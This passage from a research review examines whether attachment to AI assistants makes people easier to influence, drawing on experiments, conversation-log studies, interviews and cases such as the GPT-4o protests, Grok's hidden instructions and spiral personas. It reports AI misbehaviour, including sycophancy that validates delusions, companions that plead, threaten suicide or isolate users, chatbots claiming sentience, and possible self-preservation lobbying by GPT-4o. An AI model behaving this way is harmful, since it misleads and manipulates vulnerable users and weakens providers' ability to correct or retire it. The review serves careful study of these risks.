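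This convergence is reassuring about entrenchment but somewhat less so about society-wide influence. If an assistant gives both sides the same new considerations, whoever shapes those considerations has a way to move both sides. But a narrower gap doesn't imply that the average has moved. Two equal-sized camps at 30 and 70 could meet at 50, which would leave the average unchanged, or at 60, which would raise it. People who used AI at least weekly also converged more than others, which could mean that regular users are more open to influence or that they are better at getting useful answers. Political convictions may also be harder to change. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which standard models had no effect on attitudes to four highly polarised issues.

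*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, October 2026) found a shift in the average rating in an experiment on views of feminism. 616 UK adults rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far. Some then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. The model had instructions to hold that feminism had not gone far enough, to hold that it had gone too far, or to take no particular stance, but it had no instructions to persuade anyone.

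Compared with the control group, the "not far enough" version moved opinions 0.96 points in its direction, and the "too far" version moved them 0.38 points in the other. The version without a stance was sycophantic in 98% of its conversations, yet it moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough", the equivalent of nearly 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A model can therefore be sycophantic to almost everybody and still shift the group's opinion in one direction, because how it treats a person is separate from what it argues. The experiment covered one topic and one model, since retired, so it cannot show how common such shifts are.

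Frantzi and colleagues also looked for a link between sycophancy and persuasion. After sycophantic conversations, people felt better and more in agreement with the model, and they rated the conversations as more persuasive, but their opinions had not moved any further. People seem to mistake a pleasant conversation for a convincing one, so they may be bad judges of how much an assistant has influenced them.

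The lack of a link with sycophancy deserves only moderate weight. The researchers observed sycophancy rather than assigning it, and only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked it. With so few to compare, the estimate is compatible with an effect of nearly half a point in either direction, larger than the tilt of the version without a stance.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have built a bond between people and an assistant and then tested whether the bond made them easier to persuade. Several trials have done part of this. Kirk and colleagues built attachment and shifted beliefs about AI consciousness, but their policy ratings remain unpublished. Guingrich and Graziano did not measure opinions, and De Freitas and colleagues allowed at most 15 minutes for a bond to form. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) examines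 an icebreaker session before a persuasive dialogue, but participants build rapport with a second AI, which plays a fellow listener who comes to accept the argument.

A trial that could settle whether reliance makes people easier to influence would have two stages. In the first, lasting at least a month, half of the participants would discuss their personal lives with a warm assistant, and the other half would spend the same number of minutes with a plain one on recipes and spreadsheets. Neither group would talk about politics. The groups should differ in topic as well as tone, because warmth alone raised reliance by less than 3 points out of 100 in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, which is probably too little to have much effect on influence.

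Then everyone would discuss an unfamiliar policy with the assistant, which the researchers would randomly assign to argue for or against it. The arguments and tone at this stage would have to be the same for everyone, or the trial would repeat the Harborview experiment and measure the effect of a friendly manner. The amount of flattery would also have to be the same, which takes some care because training a model to be warm can make it more sycophantic.

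Let F be the average opinion of people who heard the case for the policy and A the average of those who heard the case against. Half the difference between them is the persuasion effect, and what matters is how much larger it is among the bonded participants:

effect of the bond = ½(F − A) among bonded people − ½(F − A) among the others

If the bonded averages were 62 and 38, and the others 59 and 41, the persuasion effect would be 12 points for bonded participants and 9 for the others, so the bond would have added 3. If opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for people's starting positions, a trial with about 1,400 participants would have an 80% chance of detecting that 3-point difference. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues had 2,028, so recruiting enough people is not the obstacle.

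With twice as many participants, half could hear the arguments from an assistant they had never used. If they were persuaded as easily as those who heard them from their own assistant, the month of use would have made them more trusting of AI in general, and a rival's assistant could exploit that trust just as easily. Switching memory on for some participants and off for others would test Knox and colleagues' point about intimate knowledge separately from attachment. The researchers should also offer a real petition to sign and question everyone again a month later. They should include people who dropped out in the analysis, since those who disliked their assistant would be the most likely to leave.

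If the bond added nothing, reliance could still increase influence through the number of conversations, but each conversation would be no more persuasive than it is to someone without that bond. The bond could also reduce influence, if people quickly notice when a confidant starts to campaign. An ethics committee would probably hesitate over a study that deliberately makes people attached to an assistant and then uses that attachment against their judgement. It might insist on obscure or invented issues, as in Harborview, but those are also the issues on which people are easiest to persuade.

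## Observation of real use: conversation records and interviews

Researchers who study ordinary conversations can observe users who are already attached to an assistant, so they don't have to create the attachment themselves. But they don't choose which assistants these people use or how they use them, so any link they find between attachment and harm is only a correlation.

### A week of conversations with Claude

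*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,499,397 conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. It looked for situational disempowerment, in which a person's beliefs are inaccurate, or their value judgements or actions do not reflect their own values. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, Claude's provider.

One example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife. Or she might be short of time, ask the assistant to write her public comment, and submit something that doesn't express her view.

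Transcripts rarely show what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured a conversation's potential to lead to one of these outcomes. They separately counted signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

AI models read the conversations instead of people, to protect privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as routine coding, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model, then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of potential harm and for four conditions that the researchers expected to make harm more likely. The table shows the share of conversations rated "severe" for each.

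| What the model looked for | What counts as severe | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) |
| Delegated value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Delegated actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
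| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The user's sense of identity depends on the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Dependence | The user cannot get through the day without the AI | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | The user submits to the AI as to a ruler or a god | 1 in 3,900 |

Milder cases were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind of potential harm. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

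About 720 conversations (0.048%) contained signs that a distorted belief had taken hold, roughly a tenth of the number with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs. Some of these users ended relationships or confronted people they believed were conspiring against them. Another 270 or so conversations (0.018%) contained signs of regretted or misdirected actions, typically a message to a partner or relative that Claude had helped to write. The researchers found no signs that a distorted value judgement had taken hold, but people whose values have shifted may not notice. They think all these figures are probably underestimates, because users who regret following advice may never return to say so.

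Errors by the models could also push the figures up. Over 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but that test is lenient on a four-level scale, because a moderate case rated as severe would pass. Outsiders also have few ways to check the figures. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups use its analysis tool to study about 250,000 conversations, but they saw only categories and percentages. The company found that a badly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories, and that such mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the original conversations. One of the groups, at Stanford University, found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude wrote instead of using it verbatim. Users who send Claude's messages word for word therefore seem to be a minority.

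### From conversations to people

To show what these rates could mean, Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000

So 76,000 conversations a day would have severe potential for distorted beliefs, and about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. Signs that a distorted belief had taken hold would appear in 48,000, and signs of a regretted or misdirected action in 18,000.

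The number of people affected could differ greatly from these daily figures, because the study did not link conversations by the same user. Over a year, the total would be 48,000 if the same people had one of these conversations every day, and 17.5 million if nobody had more than one. Even if everyone affected came to believe the same thing, 48,000 people spread around the world would rarely decide a national election, but 17.5 million might.

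The example also applies Claude's rates to a service the size of ChatGPT. An assistant whose users talked less about software and more about their marriages would have higher rates if it behaved as Claude does. But other models may handle such conversations better or worse, and each attracts different users.

### Attachment, authority and harm

Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, the study found that signs that harm had occurred became more common as attachment, dependence, vulnerability or deference to the AI became more severe. This is its most relevant result for the claim that reliance makes people easier to influence. These signs were most strongly associated with attachment and with treating the AI as an authority. The attachment often involved emotional reliance, since the most common role attached users gave Claude was substitute therapist, ahead of romantic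 partner.

This seems to conflict with the Harborview experiment, in which people who trusted the assistant emotionally changed their views less. The two findings may be compatible, because the Harborview participants had only just started using their assistant, and it was arguing against the experts. Many of the emotionally attached Claude users were presumably hearing what they already wanted to believe.

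There are also good reasons to doubt that the association is causal. A person in a manic episode might both declare love for Claude and adopt a grandiose belief, without either causing the other. Long conversations give a classifier more chances to find both attachment and harm. The same model also rated both from the same text, so a remark such as "you know better than me" could have affected more than one rating.

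The authority measure was meant to identify users who deferred to Claude, but it also flagged users who made Claude defer to them, for example by having it call them "Master". This was the second most common pattern among the 539 flagged conversations that the researchers examined.

### Which way the conversations pushed

Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by validating what the user had already said. The next most common way was unwarranted precision, such as giving exact odds for something unknowable, and Claude rarely fabricated anything outright. Most conversations with potential for distorted beliefs escalated as users built larger theories on each confirmation, much as in the loop that Dohnány and colleagues describe.

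Anthropic concludes in its summary of the study that the problem comes from people giving up their judgement, not from Claude "pushing in a certain direction". The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the details support it. Users nearly always asked for the moral verdicts they received and rarely disputed them. Like the flattery in the experiments, confirming each person's own suspicions does not move a population's beliefs in a common direction.

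One possible exception is advice about people who are not in the conversation. Claude sometimes called a user's partner toxic or narcissistic and told the user to leave, though it had heard only one side of the quarrel. If a husband and wife each consulted it about the same argument, it might tell each that the other was at fault. They would then hold opposite beliefs, but both would be closer to separating. Across millions of couples, this kind of drift could raise the divorce rate without anyone intending it. The study can't show whether this happens, because it has no record of what the couples would have done without Claude.

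Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) still found sycophancy in a later sample of about 38,000 requests for advice from March and April 2026. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship problems and tested them by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, although Anthropic can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data. If such improvements carry over to ordinary use, a provider can reduce sycophancy in a single release.

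In the December sample, signs that harm had taken hold appeared in about 0.65% of conversations on society and culture, compared with 0.57% of those on relationships and lifestyle. Society and culture presumably includes politics, so the higher rate is a reason to take political effects seriously. But the published results don't show whether the beliefs leaned left, right or neither way. The examples, which include supposed surveillance by intelligence agencies, property fraud and dead people who were secretly alive, share no obvious political direction.

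### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Assistants could also push many users in the same direction through the way they argue in everyday conversations, even when nobody has told them to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) audited five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, for this behavior. They turned 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge into opening questions. A model then played the user in 15 styles, such as venting or arguing, across 6,000 conversations. About half of the design was a comparison in which the answering model was told to persuade.

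Without such instructions, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique, according to the model's labels. So did 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the original posts. The rate of nearly 100% mostly reflects how broad the list of 40 techniques is. It includes logical appeals and encouragement, so a reply that gives a reason for its advice would count.

The differences between topics are more informative. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% of all replies, and affirmation and compliments were also more common. A good friend would probably respond the same way. Still, the people most likely to rely on an assistant emotionally would also receive the most reassurance from it, including when they were wrong.

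The comparison with deliberate persuasion may help detect steering. When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to persuade, invitations to reflect fell by 17.6 percentage points, to 3.7% of replies, and framing (presenting a subject so as to emphasise one side) rose by 18.4 points. An auditor could watch for a sudden change like this, but a provider that knew about the test could tell its model to keep asking reflective questions. The audit involved no human users, so it doesn't show whether anyone believes what the models write.

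### What users approve of

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average in conversations where users seemed to have acted against their own values, often with signs of regret.

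However, users who seemed to have adopted a false belief gave above-average ratings, as one would expect from people who don't know that their belief is false. A provider could therefore use ratings to detect that its assistant was writing regrettable messages to people's former partners, but they would be little help in detecting that it was misleading users about the world.

To see whether training on such preferences would make matters worse, the researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite harmful answers. They generated up to 32 answers to each and used one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, to select the highest-scoring one. Generating more answers to choose from did not substantially change how often the selected answer was harmful. This preference model had been used to train for honesty and harmlessness as well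 as helpfulness, so the result is some evidence that a careful provider can avoid amplifying what users reward, although selecting answers this way did not reduce the harm either.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose during 2025, most sharply around June, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a move towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise took several months, which suggests the new models were not the only cause.

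Part of the rise may have come from changes in who left ratings. As models improved, fewer people would have had reason to complain about broken code, so personal conversations would have made up more of the sample. People may also have become more comfortable confiding in Claude as they got used to it. If so, emotional reliance could continue to grow even if assistants stopped getting warmer. Signs that harm had actually taken hold, however, increased in the summer and then fell towards the end of the year.

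### Complete histories from people who were harmed

Single conversations cannot show how a bond develops. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected many conversations from each of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot. The records contained 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. Many participants came from a support group, so the study can describe severe cases but not how common they are.

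All 19 users had expressed friendship or romantic interest towards the chatbot. On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. But users were less likely than usual to voice a delusional belief in those three messages.

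The participants' delusions included faster-than-light travel, supernatural powers and a mission to unite the world's religions, but all 19 participants treated the chatbot as sentient. In 18 of the records, it had claimed or implied that it was. Warm models shifted beliefs in the same direction in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. However, the unanimity is partly a result of how Moore and colleagues chose their sample, because they excluded records without signs of delusion and counted belief in the chatbot's sentience as one such sign.

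They also used a model to label the messages, then checked its most sensitive labels by hand. Of 133 messages the model had labelled as expressing violent thoughts, only 82 actually expressed them. This is another reason to treat the counts from Claude as approximate.

### Companions that plead

Interviews can reveal what it is like to try to leave a relationship with an AI. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, spoke to 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. Six had formed the relationship with a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, so the study was not limited to companion apps.

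When one woman tried to break up with a possessive character on Character.AI, it threatened to kill itself. Another was visiting her boyfriend when her companion sent phone notifications asking why she was with someone else. A third said her companion would block her during arguments, and that winning it back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more. When a student told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. These tactics, used on real users, are harsher than most in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues.

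Some companions also competed with the people around the user. When one woman's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand what the concert meant to her, and promised to stand by her even if others didn't. She said its validation led her to trust it more and seek its judgement more often. Her account directly describes comfort leading to deference, but she is only one person. By contrast, another participant's Replika encouraged her to go out and talk to people, while reminding her that it would always be there.

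Six of the 16 relationships had ended, including the one with the suicide threat, so the pressure did not always work. The participants had volunteered and chose which chats to share, and some had already posted publicly about their relationships. Chen and Hiniker attribute the behaviour to companies' desire for profit, but they saw only what the companions wrote, not how the companies designed them. Another user had created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character from a book. In the episodes Chen and Hiniker describe, the companions pressed people for time, affection, sex or money, but never to change a political opinion.

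## Case reports: what happened when companies changed or steered their assistants

The companions in those interviews pressured one person at a time, but a provider can change every user's companion overnight, and several have done so. Users' reactions are some of the best evidence of how much leverage providers and users have over each other. These cases are public because somebody noticed the change, so they can't show how often providers alter an assistant's slant unnoticed.

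### Replika, GPT-4o and the power of a protest

In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children. At about the same time, the company removed erotic roleplay from the app for users everywhere. People who had treated their Replika as a partner found that it now changed the subject. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) cites a case study in which users equated this with their companion's death. In late March the chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, restored the old version only for people who had signed up before February, and who might therefore already be attached.

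OpenAI faced the same reaction on a larger scale. On 7 August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users, with little warning. Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and one student told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". According to Sources' *OpenAI’s 4o Valentine’s breakup*, OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, and the backlash had clearly surprised its leaders. Paying users got GPT-4o back as an optional older model.

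The protest was small compared with ChatGPT's audience. Lai found 1,482 English posts using the hashtag on X over nine days, from only 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described depending on it for work, so grief was not the only motive. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a much larger collection. Of the about 57,000 posts that the researchers could classify, 10.9% concerned collective action and 9.7% concerned users' rights and AI governance. People mourned in other languages too. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over a model that felt like a friend.

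Lai argues that losing the choice of model turned private complaints into a protest about rights. The evidence is a correlation between two kinds of wording, complaints about lost choice and claims about rights. These are so close in meaning that we would expect them to occur together anyway.

OpenAI's second attempt to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove the model on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. More than 21,000 people signed a petition against the removal, according to Small (2026) in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*. OpenAI was also facing wrongful death lawsuits that mentioned the model.

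The 0.1% probably understates how many people wanted GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* cites estimates from early 2025 that about 5% of users paid. If that was still true, roughly one in 50 paying users chose GPT-4o each day.

The protest therefore gave its supporters about six more months with the old model. OpenAI says the feedback also directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, where it worked on personality and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. These changes may matter more for society-wide influence than the delay, because only a small minority demanded a warmer assistant, but the new models went to everyone. Attachment can make assistants warmer through protest like this, as well as through training on users' approval.

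### Who companion users think is in charge

*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 people who had been in a close relationship with an AI for at least two months, 93% of whom had used ChatGPT for it. Asked how much various parties influenced the relationship, participants ranked themselves first, then the companion, then the company, with online communities and the people around them lower. The gap between participants and the company was statistically significant, but the gap between the companion and the company was not.

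That doesn't show that the companion and the company have equal influence. With only 43 answers, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the researchers used a test designed for separate groups although the same people had rated both. They had also discarded most of the 502 responses as spam or low quality. Above all, the survey measured how much control people thought each party had over their relationship, and none of the questions was about politics.

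The interviews with 13 users suggest why people might rank the company below a companion that it can rewrite at will. The users generally described updates as outside forces acting on the companion, and some complained that the company had "censored" it or would not let it speak. Someone who thinks this way will blame OpenAI when the companion refuses a request but treat the companion's opinions as its own. This would help a provider that wanted to steer such a user, because a slanted opinion would seem to come from the companion the user trusts. One woman attributed her decision to leave a religion to her companion's influence, although nothing suggests that a company had intended it.

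### Whether GPT-4o defended itself

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to be sensitive to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. On this view, the attachment is itself a safety problem, because a company might struggle to withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that an OpenAI employee known as roon received quite a few private messages asking for GPT-4o's return, and thought that GPT-4o had clearly written many of them.

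GPT-4o had influence in the sense that its manner made people fond of it, and their fondness kept it in service. An old railway line has the same kind of influence if its passengers campaign to save it. To have influence in a stronger sense, a model would have to work towards its own survival and try another approach when one failed.

The messages to roon are poor evidence of that. People who use ChatGPT for most of their writing would naturally use it for a plea to OpenAI, and GPT-4o would presumably have drafted a letter in favour of its own retirement for anyone who asked. Conversations in which the model raised the subject and asked for help would be better evidence. Some of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed described such conversations, in which their companions panicked, said they were afraid of disappearing or urged their users to move them to another platform. But a model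 playing a devoted partner would be expected to plead when it learned of a separation, as such a character would in a novel.

If companies keep the models that people fight for and copy their personalities into the next ones, the traits that inspire loyalty will spread, whether or not the models want anything. Accounts of the #Keep4o campaign will also end up in the training data of later models, which could learn that such campaigns can work.

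### Personas that spread from user to user

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) claims that models influence people for their own ends. From about the start of April 2025, a growing number of Reddit users announced that their ChatGPT had "awakened". In the pattern Lopez describes, the chatbot takes on a named persona, claims to be self-aware and writes at length about spirals and recursion. The user posts these writings online and gradually drops other interests.

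Many pairs of user and persona then begin a project. Some publish "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others write "spores", which record enough about one persona to recreate it on a different model. Some write manifestos, including ones explicitly intended for the training data of future models, and some campaign for AI rights. Lopez calls the relationship parasitic when it harms the user, and judges that most of these relationships do, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs.

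Lopez went through hundreds of accounts by hand, perhaps thousands, and admits to being unsure what they show. The exploration is careful, but it is weak evidence of how common or harmful the pattern is. Lopez did not take a random sample, and nobody else appears to have classified the same accounts. A search of public posts inevitably finds people who spread their personas and misses those who kept them private. Lopez also found few transcripts, so it is often impossible to tell whether a manifesto was the user's idea or the chatbot's.

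The full chat histories collected by Moore and colleagues fill part of this gap, though only for people who had reported harm. In one, the user cited articles and friends' accounts as evidence that the chatbot was not sentient. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others had tried to suppress. Another user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die.

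TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) reports Lopez's rough estimate that there were 10,000 cases at one point in 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users that spring, so this would be one case for every 50,000 users. Lopez's follow-up for CivAI found that about 30% of cases led to a project. That would be 3,000 projects, far too few to shift public opinion but enough to fill some online forums.

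The personas still matter for the argument because, unlike flattery, they seem to push people toward the same beliefs. Users with very different backgrounds came to defend the same claims about AI consciousness and rights. Copying explains some of this, since users visited the same forums and tried the same seeds. But Lopez thinks the themes mostly arose independently, and cites as evidence that users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts.

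Two laboratory results support the idea that the tendency lies within the models. Lopez induced similar behaviour in Google's small Gemma 3 model, whose training data ended in August 2024, before the wave began. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite prompts meant to spread an idea among AI agents, and selected the versions that spread best. Talk of consciousness, persistence and resonance kept emerging, largely regardless of the idea being spread, which in one case was a love of whales.

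The experiment involved no human users, and some of its models could have learned these themes from the posts of 2025. It also found that the spread was easy to prevent, since a brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. (*Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) also notes that communities interested in AI sentience have converged on the image of the spiral, but it cites Lopez, so it isn't a fully independent observation.)

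A commenter on Lopez's original post raised a good objection to the comparison with parasites. Anyone who believed that a sentient being was in trouble would try to help it, so the users' beliefs alone may explain their behaviour. *Persona Parasitology* corrects the comparison differently, arguing that the idea replicates rather than the persona, which may sincerely mean well. It predicted that distinct strains, each suited to a different way of spreading, would appear within about a year, and said that continued uniformity in late 2026 would count against strong selection. TechRepublic's August 2026 account still describes the same spirals and interest in AI rights, which is mild evidence that little selection has taken place.

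About half of the accounts that Lopez followed stopped posting such material after OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025. TechRepublic, citing The Verge, says posts fell sharply again after the model's final retirement in February 2026. Newer models can still produce similar personas, but these declines suggest that most of the phenomenon depended on one product, and that OpenAI could largely end it by withdrawing that product.

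### Grok and DeepSeek

xAI provides the clearest examples of steering, or attempted steering, through hidden instructions. In February 2025, users who asked Grok about its instructions found one telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had made the change without approval, and the company quickly removed it.

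The unauthorised change of 14 May was even easier to spot. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and users noticed within hours. xAI explained the change the next day and promised a round-the-clock monitoring team.

Then in July, Grok praised Hitler in public posts, days after xAI had told it to assume that the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI removed posts the same day and later apologised, blaming an update that had been active for 16 hours.

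People caught these changes quickly because the changes were crude and because Grok answers in public on X, where thousands of users can compare its replies. An instruction that applied only when somebody asked about South Africa would have attracted less attention, especially in an assistant whose conversations are private. Publishing prompts, as xAI promised to do, does not expose a slant that comes from training. It is also unclear whether Grok changed anyone's views. In experiments, suspicion of bias made ChatGPT less persuasive, so an assistant may lose some influence if people catch the company steering it.

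DeepSeek's slant became public knowledge within days of its app becoming popular in January 2025, largely because people looked for it. The assistant would not discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 and gave Beijing's position on Taiwan. Sometimes it began a fuller answer and then deleted it.

Unlike xAI, DeepSeek did not change course after the slant was exposed. Chinese rules in force since 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek could not simply have dropped the slant at home if its users had complained. DeepSeek had released the model for anyone to modify, and in February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version retrained to answer such questions. But people who confide in DeepSeek's own app still get the original slant.

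### The flattering update and the one before it

OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 reached many more people than Grok's changes did, although nobody intended its effects. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and had fully reversed it by Tuesday 29 April. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the older version back before paying users did.

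OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it among its pre-release checks. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Afterwards it promised to announce even subtle changes and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

OpenAI reversed the update five days after releasing it, which is fast for a product with 500 million weekly users. But Lopez suspects that an earlier update, on 27 March, started the wave of spiral personas. If so, the version that OpenAI restored in late April was probably the one that had started it. The only evidence for blaming the March update is its timing, and the expansion of ChatGPT's memory on 10 April could also have been the cause. Whatever the cause, it is troubling that users and staff noticed a change in tone over one weekend, while an effect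 that built up over weeks in a small share of users continued until the company withdrew the model for other reasons.

### Advertising in late 2026

Advertising gives a provider a commercial reason to influence its users. In January 2026, OpenAI announced its first advertising tests and promised to label advertisements, place them below ChatGPT's answers and keep them from affecting those answers. According to The Decoder, it also promised not to sell conversations to advertisers and to keep advertisements away from sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. Altman had earlier warned that it was easy to imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT told people what to buy.

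ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that the expansion on 21 October brought the total to 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. Only the Free and Go plans carry ads. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI is on course for $2.5 billion in advertising bookings this year. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* reports that in October OpenAI also repeated its promise about answers and described controls meant to keep ads away from emotionally vulnerable prompts. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of advertising.

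Labelled advertisements are unlikely to push public opinion in one direction, because most of the 100,000 advertisers compete with one another for customers and politics is excluded. But OpenAI could keep all these promises and still train ChatGPT to hold people's attention for longer, which would increase advertising revenue without changing its recommendations. Keeping advertisements out of emotional conversations would not remove that incentive, because a man who comes back every night to talk about his divorce will at some point also ask about flats and furniture, and advertisements can appear there.

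Advertising may also move closer to the conversation. CNA reports that OpenAI has begun testing agents sponsored by businesses, and PYMNTS quotes the company as exploring "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT. The Decoder cites a report that OpenAI has considered using ChatGPT's memory to personalise advertisements. Users can easily recognise a labelled box below an answer, but they may find it harder to remember who is paying for a friendly agent, especially if it appears in the same window as the assistant they confide in.

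Outsiders could test whether advertisements affect answers by asking the same questions on free accounts and on Plus accounts, which carry no advertisements. But the two plans may use different models, so a better test would be whether an advertiser's products appear more often in answers once its campaign starts and less often once it ends.

### Switching and the law

Bad publicity led xAI and OpenAI to reverse abrupt changes within days. Providers also risk losing customers. Many of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed had moved their companions from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini or a model on their own computer by copying over their instructions and long records of past conversations. One said her companion on Grok still said all the same things, though a little less poetically. Sources describes a woman who cancelled a $20 ChatGPT subscription and paid $130 for Anthropic's top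 plan. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that others tried to recreate GPT-4o themselves.

So an assistant's memory does less to keep people with a provider than one might expect, at least when they are devoted enough to copy it by hand. Still, most of the people Lee and colleagues surveyed preferred to stay on the same platform. Those who left did so because their companion's manner had changed, which a user can notice in one evening. Users would have no such signal if an assistant stayed just as warm while gradually slanting its answers about a tax measure. The threat of losing customers therefore discourages changes to an assistant's personality much more than changes to its politics, and a provider that wanted to steer people would have good reason to keep the personality the same.

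California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to tell users they are talking to an AI if a user might reasonably think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. For users they know are minors, operators must also send break reminders at least every three hours and provide protection from sexual material. People injured by a violation can sue. These are sensible protections against individual harm, but a companion chatbot could comply with all of them and still recommend the same candidate to every adult who asked.

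China's internet regulator went further in its December 2025 draft rules for human-like AI services. The draft barred providers from designing services to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or make them dependent. It also prohibited manipulating users into unreasonable decisions and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Such rules could cover gradual influence by a company. But the draft also required training data to reflect core socialist values, so it would restrain companies from steering users for their own purposes while requiring them to follow the state's line.

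The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting the behaviour of individuals or groups by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

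The ban might well apply if a provider secretly told its assistant to lie about a candidate in the week before an election. It would be much harder to apply if accurate but selective answers produced a two-point shift over three years. A regulator would have to show that the selection amounted to manipulation or deception, that it changed people's decisions, and that significant harm was likely to follow. Even showing that the assistant caused the shift would require comparing similar people who had received different answers, and the provider holds most of the records needed to do that.

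## Population estimates: from effects on individuals to shifts in public opinion

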